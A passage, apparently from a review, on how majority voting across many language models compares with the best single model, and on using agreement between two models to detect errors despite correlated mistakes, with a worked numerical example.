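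Majority voting across the 15 models beat their average accuracy of 74.6% by nearly ten percentage points and did better than 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it does not help. They blame correlated errors, but the vote also counted all the models equally, even though their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The mixed ensemble in the first self-consistency experiments had the same handicap. The vote would have helped anyone who had to pick a model at random, though using the best model alone would have been better for anyone who already knew which it was.

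### Why a second model can still give a useful warning

Most of this evidence of limits is about getting better answers, whereas the gains from SAC3 onwards are about detecting bad ones. A vote can be less accurate than the best model and still give good warning of errors. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. So when the models were unanimous, the answer was right at least 95% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the vote overall, but they were unanimous on only about a third of the questions. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51, so as many as 15% of the unanimous verdicts may have been wrong.

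Two models can also both be wrong without agreeing if the question is open-ended, because there are many possible wrong answers. Chen's 67 models, for example, did not necessarily give the same wrong answer to the 17 problems that none of them solved. In a true-or-false test, two wrong verdicts are always the same, so comparing them never reveals a shared error.

As a rough calculation, suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors. Suppose also that each model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, so repeated sampling would catch none of these errors. By the shared-error formula, both models are wrong on about 42 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as the average pair did on HELM, comparing their answers misses 25 of the first model's errors and catches the other 75. It also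 raises 58 false alarms, on questions where only the second model is wrong. The two models agree on 867 answers, and the error rate among these is 2.9%, down from 10%.

If the two models' errors were independent, with the same 60% chance of matching when both are wrong, only 6 errors would go unnoticed. Correlation quadruples that number, but the second model still catches three-quarters of the errors in this example. The benefit shrinks if the models match on more of their shared errors, as accurate models tend to. The benefit is also smaller for a model whose errors vary from sample to sample, because repeated sampling would already have caught some of them.
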